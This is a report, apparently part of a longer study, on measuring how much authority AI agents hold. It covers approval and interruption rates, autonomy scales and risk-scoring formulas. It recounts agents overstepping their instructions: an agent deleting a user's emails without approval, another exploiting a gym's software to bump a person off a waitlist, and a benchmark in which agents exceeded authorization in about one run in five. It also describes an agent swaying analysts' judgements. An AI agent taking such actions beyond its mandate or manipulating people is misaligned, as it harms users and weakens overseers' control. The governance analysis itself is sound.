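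Public data don't include this rate, so researchers use proxies. Most come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the company can follow a whole session.

**Automatic approval.** In the February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. These figures don't measure how many actions were automatically approved, since a session can contain a few actions or thousands. They also leave out some of the permissions people grant through standing rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, almost half of active command-line users had created a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything.

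**Interventions.** Newer users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. A turn runs from a user's prompt to the agent's next stop. Anthropic suggests that experienced users shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. Yet among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. We can't tell from a fall in interventions alone whether the agent needs less help or people have stopped watching. Interruption is also a weaker form of control than approval, because it can halt a long task halfway but can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

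**Running time.** The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. A long turn need not contain many actions, and a faster model that did the same work in half the time would appear less autonomous.

No later edition of the tool-call study seems to have appeared, but Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) adds a better proxy for unsupervised action, the number of actions Claude takes per prompt. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than 100. It took about five per prompt in sessions with novices and about twelve in sessions with experts. People made about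 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

To convert ten actions per prompt into a rate of unsupervised action, one would also need to know how long the actions took and how many a person had approved. The study also excludes unattended use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity and which presumably contains most of the unsupervised actions.

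### Does an unread approval count?

If a person clicks "approve" without reading, the action formally counts as supervised. This seems to happen a lot. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August the company's figure was 97%. A high approval rate is weak evidence of careless approval by itself, since most commands are harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, so they evidently read some requests more closely than others.

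A controlled experiment gives a better idea of how much people miss. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, and Anthropic published the result to support an automatic alternative to permission prompts. Still, the refusal rate would have to be corrected upward by a very large amount to suggest careful review.

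*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found only somewhat more caution. Participants approved between 40% and 67% of prompts for actions that went beyond the agent's task, depending on how the experiment had set up the permissions.

Many developers who carefully review a coding agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, which is not a significant difference. Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%).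 These results are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general.

In the survey, developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions less carefully. A count of approvals would therefore overstate supervision most where people delegate the most.

Part of the problem is that approval prompts often contain too little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most products in use show the raw command on a single line. A command that runs a setup script looks routine, and the prompt doesn't show what the script will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts with too little information. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests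 that prompts should show whether someone can recover from the action, so that users can focus on those they can't undo.

Another option is to ask for approval less often. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) reports that Claude Duet, an Anthropic agent that works while its user is away, requires approval for every payment and won't move money between bank accounts even with approval.

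Close attention doesn't guarantee independent judgement either. In the trial behind Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked with an agent on a statistical problem that involved several choices between two defensible options. A coin toss decided which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, the figure would have been about 50%, according to The Insider's Russian-language report, *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. Any record would still have listed the analysts' choices as human decisions. The researchers had deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences, so everyday influence is probably weaker.

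A company could estimate how good its approvals are by planting harmless decoys among the approval prompts. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person approves 400, which leaves 600 unsupervised. If the person catches only one decoy in eight, the company could count 50 of the 400 approvals as real supervision and raise the unsupervised number to 950. This adjustment is crude because it assumes that the share of decoys caught equals the share of prompts the person examines. Reporting both 600 and 950 seems better than choosing one.

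Automatic checks are harder to account for. In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. In this mode, a separate model called a classifier checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. In the experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Yet no person approves the actions beforehand, so the example agent's count of unsupervised actions would rise from 600 to 1,000 a day when its owner switched to auto mode.

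An index of authority should probably record that increase, because the decision to go ahead has moved from a person to software. That is a transfer of authority even when the software decides better. The index should record the quality of the automatic check in a separate entry, since a reader who saw only the jump to 1,000 might conclude that the agent had become more dangerous.

### What agents may do and what they do

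An agent's account settings are an imperfect record of its granted authority, because the owner may have told it to "only suggest changes" while the software still allows it to make them. For example, an agent's account might allow 40 operations when its owner has told it to use only ten. Suppose it uses seven operations over three months, including one outside those ten. The account settings would still show 40, and an evaluator could find the unauthorized operation only by comparing the log with the owner's instructions.

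*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) concludes that agents on shared infrastructure are routinely permitted to do more than anyone has delegated to them. In its experiments, agents overstepped only when the forbidden option was on their list of available actions, and a competitive goal made them more likely to take it.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source program, to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval. It began deleting them without approval, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a smaller test inbox, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). The agent could delete mail throughout, so her account settings would have looked the same during those weeks as on the day it failed to wait.

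The title of that article comes from an experiment by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They collected 44 real cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions, expanded them into 286 tasks, and tested four models on these in an environment where the forbidden actions were technically possible. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and the rate varied from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination of model and software. SmarterArticles takes this to mean that an agent oversteps about one in five times that someone delegates a task to it. But the tasks all derive from cases where an agent had already exceeded its instructions, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower.

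The comparisons within the experiment are more informative. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs when they consulted the user before finishing the task, compared with 21.6% when they didn't. In matched tasks, they overstepped about as often when the forbidden action caused no direct harm (20.8%) as when it did (17.9%), so a register of harmful incidents would miss many of these cases.

Users' complaints show a similar pattern. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counted 276 reports of agents that took consequential or hard-to-reverse actions without asking, and 81 of agents that asked for permission they didn't need. But people may just be more likely to report damage than an annoying question.

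Agents sometimes take actions that no permission covers. The Indian Express' *AI agents can do your tasks* reports that an Australian man asked his agent to help him move up the waiting list for a gym class, and it exploited flaws in the gym's software and removed someone ahead of him. The Insider also mentions several unintended actions by Anthropic's models on outside organisations' websites. A permission record would have shown at most that these agents could use the web.

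Measuring exercised authority therefore requires logging an agent's actions and comparing them with its instructions. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited agents' actions. In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026) proposes a coefficient for the gap between documented and practised authority in an organisation, based partly on decision logs, but has not yet tested it. Where nobody keeps a log, an index should mark exercised authority as unknown, because a zero would rank unmonitored agents as the most restrained.

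## Do autonomy levels already measure authority?

Autonomy levels rank machines on a scale, usually from full human control to none. Engineers have used such scales for almost fifty years, and companies now apply them to AI agents. There would be little need for a new index if one of these scales already measured authority, but most record who decides and leave out what the decision can change.

### From undersea robots to cars

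Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT published the best-known early scale of autonomy, which has ten levels, in a 1978 report on the remote control of undersea robots. At level 1, the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4, the computer offers a full set of options, then a few, then one. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. From level 7 up, it acts first and is less and less certain to tell the person afterwards, until at level 10 it ignores the person.

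The difference between levels 5 and 6 matters a lot for AI agents. If the person responsible falls asleep, a level 5 agent makes no payments, while a level 6 agent makes all of them. But the levels don't measure how large the payments are.

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished four functions that a system can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An agent might collect and check invoices alone but leave every payment to a person. They treated the harm a wrong action could cause as a reason to choose a lower level of automation, so that harm influences the level but isn't part of what the level measures.

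The best-known autonomy scale is J3016, the standard for driving automation from the engineering association SAE. Its levels run from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must stay engaged. At level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. At level 4, it needs no driver under those conditions, and at level 5 it needs none anywhere. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* that these levels depend on the limits of the environment, who is responsible for the driving, and who takes over when something goes wrong.

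Autonomy levels work fairly well for cars because all cars can do much the same things: steer, accelerate and brake. The biggest difference between AI agents is which actions they can take, and levels borrowed from driving leave that out.

### ALFUS and its three axes

In 2003, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a series of workshops on how to describe the autonomy of unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles, boats and submersibles. Practitioners from more than 20 government organisations attended the first. The resulting framework, described by Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, has three axes:

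- **Mission complexity** covers tactical behaviour, collaboration, planning and awareness of the situation.
- **Environmental complexity** covers how difficult the surroundings are. A pile of rubble is harder for a robot than a flat field.
- **Human independence** covers how little the system needs from people.

Each axis has its own metrics. Evaluators break a mission into tasks, score each task and combine the scores, so the result describes a robot on a particular mission in a particular place. The working group called this result an autonomy level but later renamed it "contextual autonomous capability".

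ALFUS is a useful precedent for an authority index because its developers had to combine unlike things. Its axes overlap, so a single feature can raise two scores. Rubble, for example, makes the environment more complex and the mission harder. Huang and colleagues list this overlap and the choice of weights among the framework's issues. An authority index for AI agents could have the same problem, since access to a company's bank account could raise the scores for both breadth of access and controllable resources.

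A more basic flaw of ALFUS as a measure of authority is that two of its three axes measure difficulty. Suppose someone scored software agents from 0 to 10 on each axis and averaged the scores. An agent that drafts legal briefs by itself might get 7 for mission, 4 for environment and 7 for independence, an average of 6. An agent that deletes old tables from a company's database might get 2, 2 and 8, an average of 4, even though it could erase the company's records and the first agent can only write a document. These numbers are invented, but the ranking is hard to avoid because deleting a table takes one simple command.

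### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. Each of their five levels takes its name from the user's role. In their running example, someone asks an agent for help with understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States:

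- **Level 1, operator.** The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request.
- **Level 2, collaborator.** They agree on a plan and divide the work. The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time.
- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent does the planning and the work but regularly asks the user for preferences and expertise. The user can comment but can't take over directly.
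- **Level 4, approver.** The agent contacts the user only when it's stuck, needs a password or wants sign-off on a consequential action.
- **Level 5, observer.** The user can read a log and switch the agent off, but nothing else.

In their example, Feng and colleagues give the agent the same model, tools and computer at all five levels to show that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. The level therefore doesn't indicate what the agent can access. They also give the opposite case, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day without supervision. It has high autonomy but low "agency", their word for the capacity to act intentionally. Agency partly depends on the agent's tools, so it is closer to authority.

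They propose using the levels in *autonomy certificates*. A third party, such as a government agency or a non-profit, would certify the highest level at which an agent can operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it behaves at that level and no higher, and the third party would run its own tests. If the developer added a tool that could change a database, the certificate would need renewal. An authority index could likewise require an agent to be rescored when it gains such a tool, even if nobody issued certificates.

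The proposed test is less suitable for measuring authority. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is below a chosen threshold, a user gives it a little help, then more, until it passes. The amount of help it needs determines its level. This should identify an agent that has to wait for approval, because it can't finish alone. But an incompetent agent would also need a lot of help and get a low level, even if its owner lets it run unattended. That level would understate the agent's authority, since nobody would check its mistakes before they took effect.

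### Reading autonomy from code

Tests like this require running the agent, which costs money and can cause harm. Cihon and colleagues instead inspect the orchestration code, the software that passes information between the model, its tools and other agents. They tried this on applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents, and scored two attributes of impact and three of oversight:

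| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (impact) | Conversation only | Tools for specific actions | Any code |
| Environment (impact) | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container that protects the host computer | Internet and host computer both open |
| Orchestration (oversight) | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible but finite | No set end |
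| Human in the loop (oversight) | Agent always consults the user | User decides when to stop | Agent never consults the user |
| Observability (oversight) | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Some of these ratings depend largely on one setting. AutoGen, for example, has a human input parameter that can be set to "always", "terminate" or "never", so a rater can often find its value with a text search.

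Three researchers scored ten applications and agreed on a final rating for each. Eight could run arbitrary code, seven had an unconstrained environment and seven never consulted the user. Five were in the highest category on all three measures. Developers had mostly kept AutoGen's default settings, although one application, Composio, consistently ran code outside the protective container. A framework's defaults may therefore affect many agents at once.

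The researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.64 overall and 0.65 for the human in the loop, but only 0.30 for actions, which is one of the attributes closest to authority. The low score for actions may exaggerate the disagreement, because kappa tends to be low when most cases belong in one category, as eight of these ten did. But the raters also had difficulty because developers can add tools and other frameworks that AutoGen's own settings don't show.

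Code inspection also can't establish what the agent will be connected to. One person might run an application on an empty laptop, and another might run the same application on a server that holds the keys to a customer database. Both would get the same score because the code is the same. The method measures how much freedom the developer allows the agent, but much of the agent's authority depends on whoever installs it.

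### Profiles instead of one ladder

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives each system four levels, for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and affect an environment, so it comes closest to authority. The Go-playing program AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both have autonomy level 3, but Claude also has efficacy level 3, while AlphaGo has efficacy level 1 because it can only affect a game.

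The efficacy level comes from a matrix of impact and environment:

| | Simulated | Mediated by people | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained impact | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate impact | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive impact | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Below the top row, the matrix is a sum, so one step up in impact counts as much as one step from a simulated towards a physical environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call these judgements heuristics and mention speed of action, scale of impact and reversibility as possible additions.

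The columns fit many AI agents badly. In a mediated environment, a person has to turn the agent's output into a real effect. In a physical one, the agent acts on tangible objects. An agent that transfers money or deletes a live database fits neither description, and its environment isn't simulated either. Claude's level 3, for example, is based on a "mediated" environment plus an ability to act more directly through other software. An extra column for live digital systems would help, but someone would have to decide whether making an irreversible bank transfer ranks above or below moving boxes with a robot.

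Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also suggest a mathematical measure of impact called "empowerment", the capacity of an agent to influence what it will later perceive. This measure could seriously underrate some agents. If an agent sends a payment and never learns the result, the payment would add little to its score, however large it was.

### Capability and permission

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, propose two scales for use at their employer, the oil company ExxonMobil. Capability levels run from C1 to C5, and allowed autonomy levels run from A1 to A5. Reviewers first assess capability, which sets the highest allowed autonomy level. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, they lower the level until the risk is acceptable. An application that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign.

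They describe two systems that the company deployed one level below their capability:

- One finds gaps in data from drilling sensors, works out the cause and starts a repair job. It has capability C4, but ExxonMobil allows it only A3, where a person approves consequential actions, because a bad repair job can corrupt data in other systems.
- The other helps engineers who have to review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It has capability C3 but may only give advice (A2). Nobody can undo a mistake about the size of a piece of equipment once it is down a well.

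Each sub-agent in the data system has capability C3 alone, and they reach C4 only in combination. An index that scored the sub-agents separately would miss the combined capability. Messina and Albus had already dealt with a similar problem in early work on ALFUS, which set out separate tiers for a subsystem, a system and a system of systems.

The definition of allowed autonomy includes reversibility. At A3, an action must be approved, reversible, or paired with some way to limit the damage. At A4, agents can take irreversible actions without step-by-step approval. That makes this ladder better than most at separating a harmless agent from a dangerous one, though reviewers still have to judge what counts as reversible. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's change to a repository as reversible and a control command to a chemical plant as irreversible.

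At the bottom of the scale, however, a higher level does not mean more authority. An A1 agent can carry out a small task when a person calls it, while an A2 agent can only make recommendations. An A1 agent that deletes a file on request can change more than an A2 agent that recommends which files to delete.

*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) gives an agent both an "operating envelope" and a level. The envelope lists the agent's permitted actions, accounts, tools, spending and other limits, and required approvals. The level, from 0 to 4, summarises how independently the agent may act: assist, recommend, act with approval, act within a defined mandate, or coordinate broader tasks under supervision. The paper warns that the level is not a measure of risk, and that the envelope takes precedence over it. In its fictional example, a bank's assistant can read a customer's accounts freely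 but needs the customer's approval for each payment, which puts it at level 2. The level is only a label for the envelope, which is close to a record of authority because it lists the agent's accounts and limits.

### Two agents at the same level

Suppose a publisher runs two agents overnight. One edits a draft article, and the software keeps every earlier version. The other cleans up the live subscriber database and can delete any table in it, including this month's orders, which have no backup. Neither agent consults anyone, but the publisher can read a log in the morning or switch them off.

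Feng and colleagues' scale would put both agents at level 5, and Sheridan and Verplank's ladder would also put them at the same level. Code inspection might not distinguish them either, because a tool for editing and a tool for deleting both count as "tools for specific actions". ALFUS could well rank the editing agent higher, since editing is the more complex task. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy level should separate the agents, although the matrix has no obvious column for the database. Zheng and colleagues' ladder separates them most clearly. The editing agent could fit A3 because its changes are reversible, while unsupervised and irreversible deletion belongs at A4.

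If the owner now required approval for every deletion, the database agent would drop below the editor on most of these scales. But how much its authority actually fell would depend on whether the approver reads the requests, and none of the levels account for that.

The table below shows how much of each ingredient the schemes include.

| Scheme | Breadth of access | Reversibility | Controllable resources | Unsupervised action |
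|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | No | No | No | Yes, in ten steps |
| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens | No | No | No | Yes, for each of four functions |
| SAE J3016 | Only where the car can drive itself | No | No | Yes |
| ALFUS | Type of mission and environment, not permissions | Not an axis | Not an axis | Yes, as human independence |
| Feng and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes, as the user's role |
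| Cihon and colleagues | Partly, through actions and environment | No | Only limits on memory and computing power | Yes |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Partly, through efficacy | Partly, through type of environment | No | Yes, as autonomy |
| Zheng and colleagues, allowed autonomy | Scope, from one task to a whole organisation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cuneo and colleagues, level only | In broad terms | No | No | Yes |

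Every scheme addresses supervision in some way, but none measures how many actions an agent takes. An agent that issues one refund a week without approval gets the same level as one that issues 500 a day. None of the levels takes money into account; only Cuneo and colleagues' envelope does.

### The case against ladders, and for them

In 2012, the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. It argued that levels encourage people to think that autonomy means handing a whole task to a computer and that a vehicle stays at one level throughout. But a drone might hold its course by itself while a person chooses its targets, which would put it at two levels at once. The board wanted designers to focus on how people and machines divide the work.

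AI agents have the same problem. A retailer's agent might issue small refunds by itself, ask about large ones and only draft replies to legal complaints, so no single level describes all three actions. Cuneo and colleagues handle this by keeping separate conditions for each action.

The numbers also don't carry over from one ladder to another. The payments agent from the first section, which prepares payments that a person has to approve, would be at level 5 of 10 for Sheridan and Verplank, level 2 on AI-GRACE's scale from 0 to 4, and A3 for Zheng and colleagues. For Feng and colleagues, it would probably be at level 4 of 5, because it does all the planning and the user only signs off. The names for the levels can be just as confusing. Lassiter and Bent describe an earlier ladder by Morris and colleagues in which the "consultant" is the AI, at level 2, whereas for Feng and colleagues it is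 the user, at level 3.

Some gaps between levels also matter more than others. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn revenue alone with one that needs a simple approval to do so. They consider the risks similar, even though the agents are at different levels. Going from advice to action is usually a much bigger change.

Despite these objections, ladders remain in use because they are practical. ExxonMobil's reviews involve lawyers and risk specialists as well as engineers, and Zheng and colleagues argue that reviewers would apply an overly complex scheme inconsistently or ignore it. Their short names for the allowed levels, from "hands on" to "mind off", are easy to remember. Levels also make rules easy to write. A company can use a single sentence to forbid any agent above A3 from making payments, which would be hard to do with an eleven-part authority vector.

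This defence seems right for approving and regulating agents, where a reviewer needs to make a decision and explain it. There is less evidence that people assign the levels consistently. Cihon and colleagues' agreement figures come from three raters and ten applications, and Zheng and colleagues leave variation between reviewers for future work. Consistency matters more than convenience when measuring over time, because a change in how reviewers interpret A3 could look like a change in the agents.

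### What a level can add to an index

An authority index could use an autonomy level to record how much human involvement each class of action requires. A scale that covers only involvement, such as Sheridan and Verplank's, would suit this better than one that also covers other factors, such as reversibility. Suppose a company installs backups that make an agent's actions reversible, and reviewers therefore move the agent from A4 to A3. An index that included both the allowed level and a separate measure of reversibility would count the backups twice.

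Autonomy levels, like the reversibility classes, only give an order, so they also shouldn't go into a formula as quantities, although some existing scores for AI agents use an autonomy level as an input. It makes more sense to sort actions by level and count how many fall in each.

For example, an agent might make 300 changes a day: 240 edits made without asking anyone, 50 messages that a person can veto within ten minutes, and 10 payments that need approval. On a strict definition, 290 are unsupervised, because nobody has to approve the messages before they go out. If staff reliably read the messages during the ten minutes, 240 is a fairer figure. A single autonomy level for the whole agent would not show either figure.

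## What do existing combined scores for AI agents calculate?

Several groups have published formulas that turn facts about an AI agent into one score or tier. The four described here all score risk, which depends partly on the agent's authority but also on how unpredictable the model is, whether attackers know of a flaw, and how sensitive the agent's data are. For example, fixing a security flaw in an agent lowers the risk but leaves its permissions unchanged.

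The refund agent from the first section, which pays any number of refunds of up to $200 without approval, is a useful test case. Its ratings here are based on one reasonable reading of each instrument's definitions, and another assessor could rate it differently.

### AIVSS: how severe is a flaw?

OWASP, a non-profit community that works on software security, publishes AIVSS, a scoring system for security flaws in AI agents. It is meant to help companies decide which flaws to fix first.

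Version 0.8, from March 2026, begins with a score from CVSS, an older system that the software industry uses to rate vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. For the CVSS base score, an assessor judges whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over the internet, how difficult the attack is, whether the attacker needs an account, and how badly the attack would affect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system and of other systems connected to it. Experts have assigned a score to each group of similar answers, and the calculator lowers that score for milder cases within the group.

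OWASP asks assessors scoring the effects on other systems to consider everything a hijacked agent could reach through its tools, its power to delegate and its links to other agents. This is close to the effective reach described in the second section, so the score reflects some of the agent's authority through CVSS.

The assessor then rates the agent on ten factors. Each gets 0 if the feature is absent, 0.5 if it is limited and 1 if it is fully present. The refund agent might score as follows, assuming that it remembers customers between conversations:

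| Factor | What earns a full point | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live or critical systems without approval | 1 |
| Tools | Broad tools with high authority | 0.5 |
| Natural language | Written prompts directly drive its plans and tools | 1 |
| Context | A broad range of signals drives its decisions | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Behaviour varies a lot, with weak safeguards | 1 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
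| Persistence | Memory lasts between sessions | 1 |
| Identity | Can take on other roles while running | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Complex coordination with other agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can change its tools or write and run code | 0 |
| **Factor sum** | | **6** |

The formula is:

AIVSS = (base + (10 − base) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier) × mitigation factor

The term (10 − base) is the gap between the flaw's ordinary severity and the maximum. The factor sum determines how much of that gap the agent's features fill. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown a working attack and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 if the company has weak defences or none, 0.83 for partial defences and 0.67 for strong, tested ones.

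Suppose a customer can word a message so that the refund agent pays for an order that arrived safely. Attackers already do this, and the company has no defence. If the base score is 5, the calculation goes:

(5 + 5 × 0.6 × 1) × 1 = 8.0

This counts as High, the band from 7.0 to 8.9. Strong defences would reduce the score to 5.4, which is Medium.

#### The effect of changing the formula

In version 0.5, OWASP averaged the base score and the factor sum, then multiplied the result by the threat multiplier. The same inputs would give (5 + 6) / 2 × 1 = 5.5, or Medium. A company that fixed High flaws this week and Medium ones next month would therefore fix the refund flaw at different times depending on which version it used.

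With averaging, a low factor sum could make a severe flaw look moderate. One of OWASP's examples is malicious code in a software library that takes over the agent's computer as soon as the agent starts. Its base score is 9.3, but its factor sum of 1.0 brought the final score down to 5.0 in version 0.5. In version 0.8, the final score is 9.7.

The factor sum for this example also rose from 1.0 to 6.5, although the scenario is essentially the same. The new formula would give 9.4 with the old ratings, so the re-rating made little difference to the result. Re-rating mattered much more in an example where an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant. The final score rose from 3.0 to 7.1, while the base score stayed at 2.1. The new formula would give 5.2 with the old ratings, so the new formula accounts for about half of the increase and the new ratings for the rest.

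OWASP's changes between drafts show how much the ratings depend on judgement, even when the raters designed the system. Some revision is normal, though, and OWASP received more than 1,000 public comments on version 0.5. If two companies' ratings can differ by as much as those in OWASP's two versions, a difference between their scores may be weak evidence of a difference between their agents.

The new formula also raises scores. Across OWASP's ten examples, version 0.5 gave four High scores, five Medium and one Low, while version 0.8 gives seven Critical and three High. The examples assume no effective defences, so scores in practice could be lower.

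#### Adding points that aren't quantities

OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores across flaws. The scores rank flaws, but the gap between 5 and 6 may not mean the same as the gap between 9 and 10. The factor sum has a similar problem because it adds ten ratings, treating a full point for memory as equal to a full point for acting without approval.

If a person had to approve every refund, and read each request properly, the refund agent's autonomy rating would fall from 1 to 0 and its score from 8.0 to 7.5. That change would give a person control over the money, but removing the agent's memory instead would lower the score by the same amount.

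The formula can also count the same fact twice. Powerful tools raise the tool rating, and they also raise the base score because a hijacked agent can damage more systems. An assessor might also give credit for human approval under both autonomy and mitigation.

The agent's features hardly affect the score when a flaw is already severe. Raising the factor sum from 0 to 10 adds at most 0.6 to a base of 9.4, but up to 8 to a base of 2. This makes some sense for deciding what to fix, since a flaw with a base of 9.4 is Critical anyway. It would be a strange way to measure authority, because the same new tool would raise the score a lot for one agent and hardly at all for another.

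None of the ten factors covers money. If the owner raised the limit from $200 to $20,000 per refund, the factor sum would still be 6. An assessor might raise the CVSS integrity impact from low to high, but high is the top rating, so a further increase to $2 million would not change the score. An agent with no known flaw has no AIVSS score, however much it can spend.

When a low base score becomes a high final score, OWASP sensibly recommends restricting the agent, for example by removing tools or adding oversight, because the agent's features cause most of the risk. A company could use AIVSS to find such agents even if it didn't trust the exact scores.

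### TrustX ARC: which controls does an agent need?

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores a whole agent, whether or not it has a known flaw. Companies that build agents fill in a questionnaire, which places each agent in one of three tiers. Tier 1 requires standard controls, such as documentation and audit logs. Tier 2 adds measures such as a kill switch. Tier 3 requires rigorous measures, such as third-party validation and continuous monitoring, and the agent may need approval from the company's board.

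The core of the questionnaire is twelve dimensions, each scored 1, 2 or 3. For the refund agent, the scores might be:

| Dimension | What a score of 3 means | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No real-time oversight | 3 |
| Decision scope | Decisions for the whole enterprise | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Continuous feedback loops | 1 |
| Action authority | Full authority to execute transactions | 3 |
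| System reach | Systems in other domains or at other companies | 2 |
| Blast radius | Harm across the enterprise or to the public | 3 |
| Persistence | Long-term memory | 3 |
| Reversibility | Irreversible or cascading actions | 2 |
| Control authority | Directs fleets of other agents | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Regulated or extremely valuable data | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | Harm from combining data across sessions or drawing inferences | 2 |
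| Data egress paths | Several tools or external routes by which data can leave | 2 |

These scores add up to 25 and average 2.08. The agent belongs in Tier 3 regardless of the average, because either a score of 3 on any dimension or the highest of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels is enough to put it there.

The average can't affect the tier under Liu and colleagues' rule, although they present it as a way to separate low from medium risk. Tier 1 requires a 1 on every dimension, and an average can only reach 1.5 if at least one dimension scores 2 or more, which already rules out Tier 1. The tier is the highest dimension score, except that the autonomy level can also raise a borderline agent from low to medium.

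The rule prevents eleven harmless features from hiding one serious risk. In Liu and colleagues' examples, a decision support system averages only 1.42 but falls in Tier 3 because such systems can handle regulated medical or financial data. The researchers argue that no number of low risks should offset a high one, and that early warnings help developers build safeguards.

#### No room at the top

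The drawback is that the tier stops responding once an agent reaches the top. Suppose the refund agent's owner makes three changes over a year:

- In March, the limit rises from $200 to $20,000 per refund.
- In June, the agent gains access to the account that pays suppliers.
- In October, it begins to handle refunds for three other companies.

The agent is in Tier 3 before and after every change, so someone who tracked only the company's tiers would not see that the agent's authority had grown enormously. The average might rise in October, when the agent reaches systems at other companies, but it would not reflect the change in March because action authority already scores 3.

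The tier can also stay the same when an agent's authority is reduced. If the owner required approval for every refund, autonomy would fall to 1, but the agent would still score 3 for blast radius and memory. It would stay in the top tier until the owner lowered every score of 3.

Even mild features lift an agent out of Tier 1. Liu and colleagues score typical examples of seven kinds of agent and place four in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. One of the Tier 2 agents suggests code as a programmer types. Its suggestions do nothing until the programmer accepts them, but it remembers the session and may see confidential code. Each of these features scores a 2, and either score alone is enough to put the agent in Tier 2.

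The examples also show how uncertain the scores are. The transaction agent, which executes purchases and payments, gets only 1 for action authority, the score for agents that read or advise. It also gets 1 for reversibility, the score for fully reversible actions. Under the published definitions, an agent with full authority to execute transactions should score 3 and belong in Tier 3, but the example puts it in Tier 2. As a result, it ranks below the decision support system, which leaves the final decision to a person.

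Liu and colleagues call subjective scoring a primary limitation. They also call the result a snapshot and recommend a new assessment whenever an agent's capabilities, tools or setting change. Reassessment would keep the questionnaire current, but the refund agent still couldn't move to a fourth tier, because there are only three.

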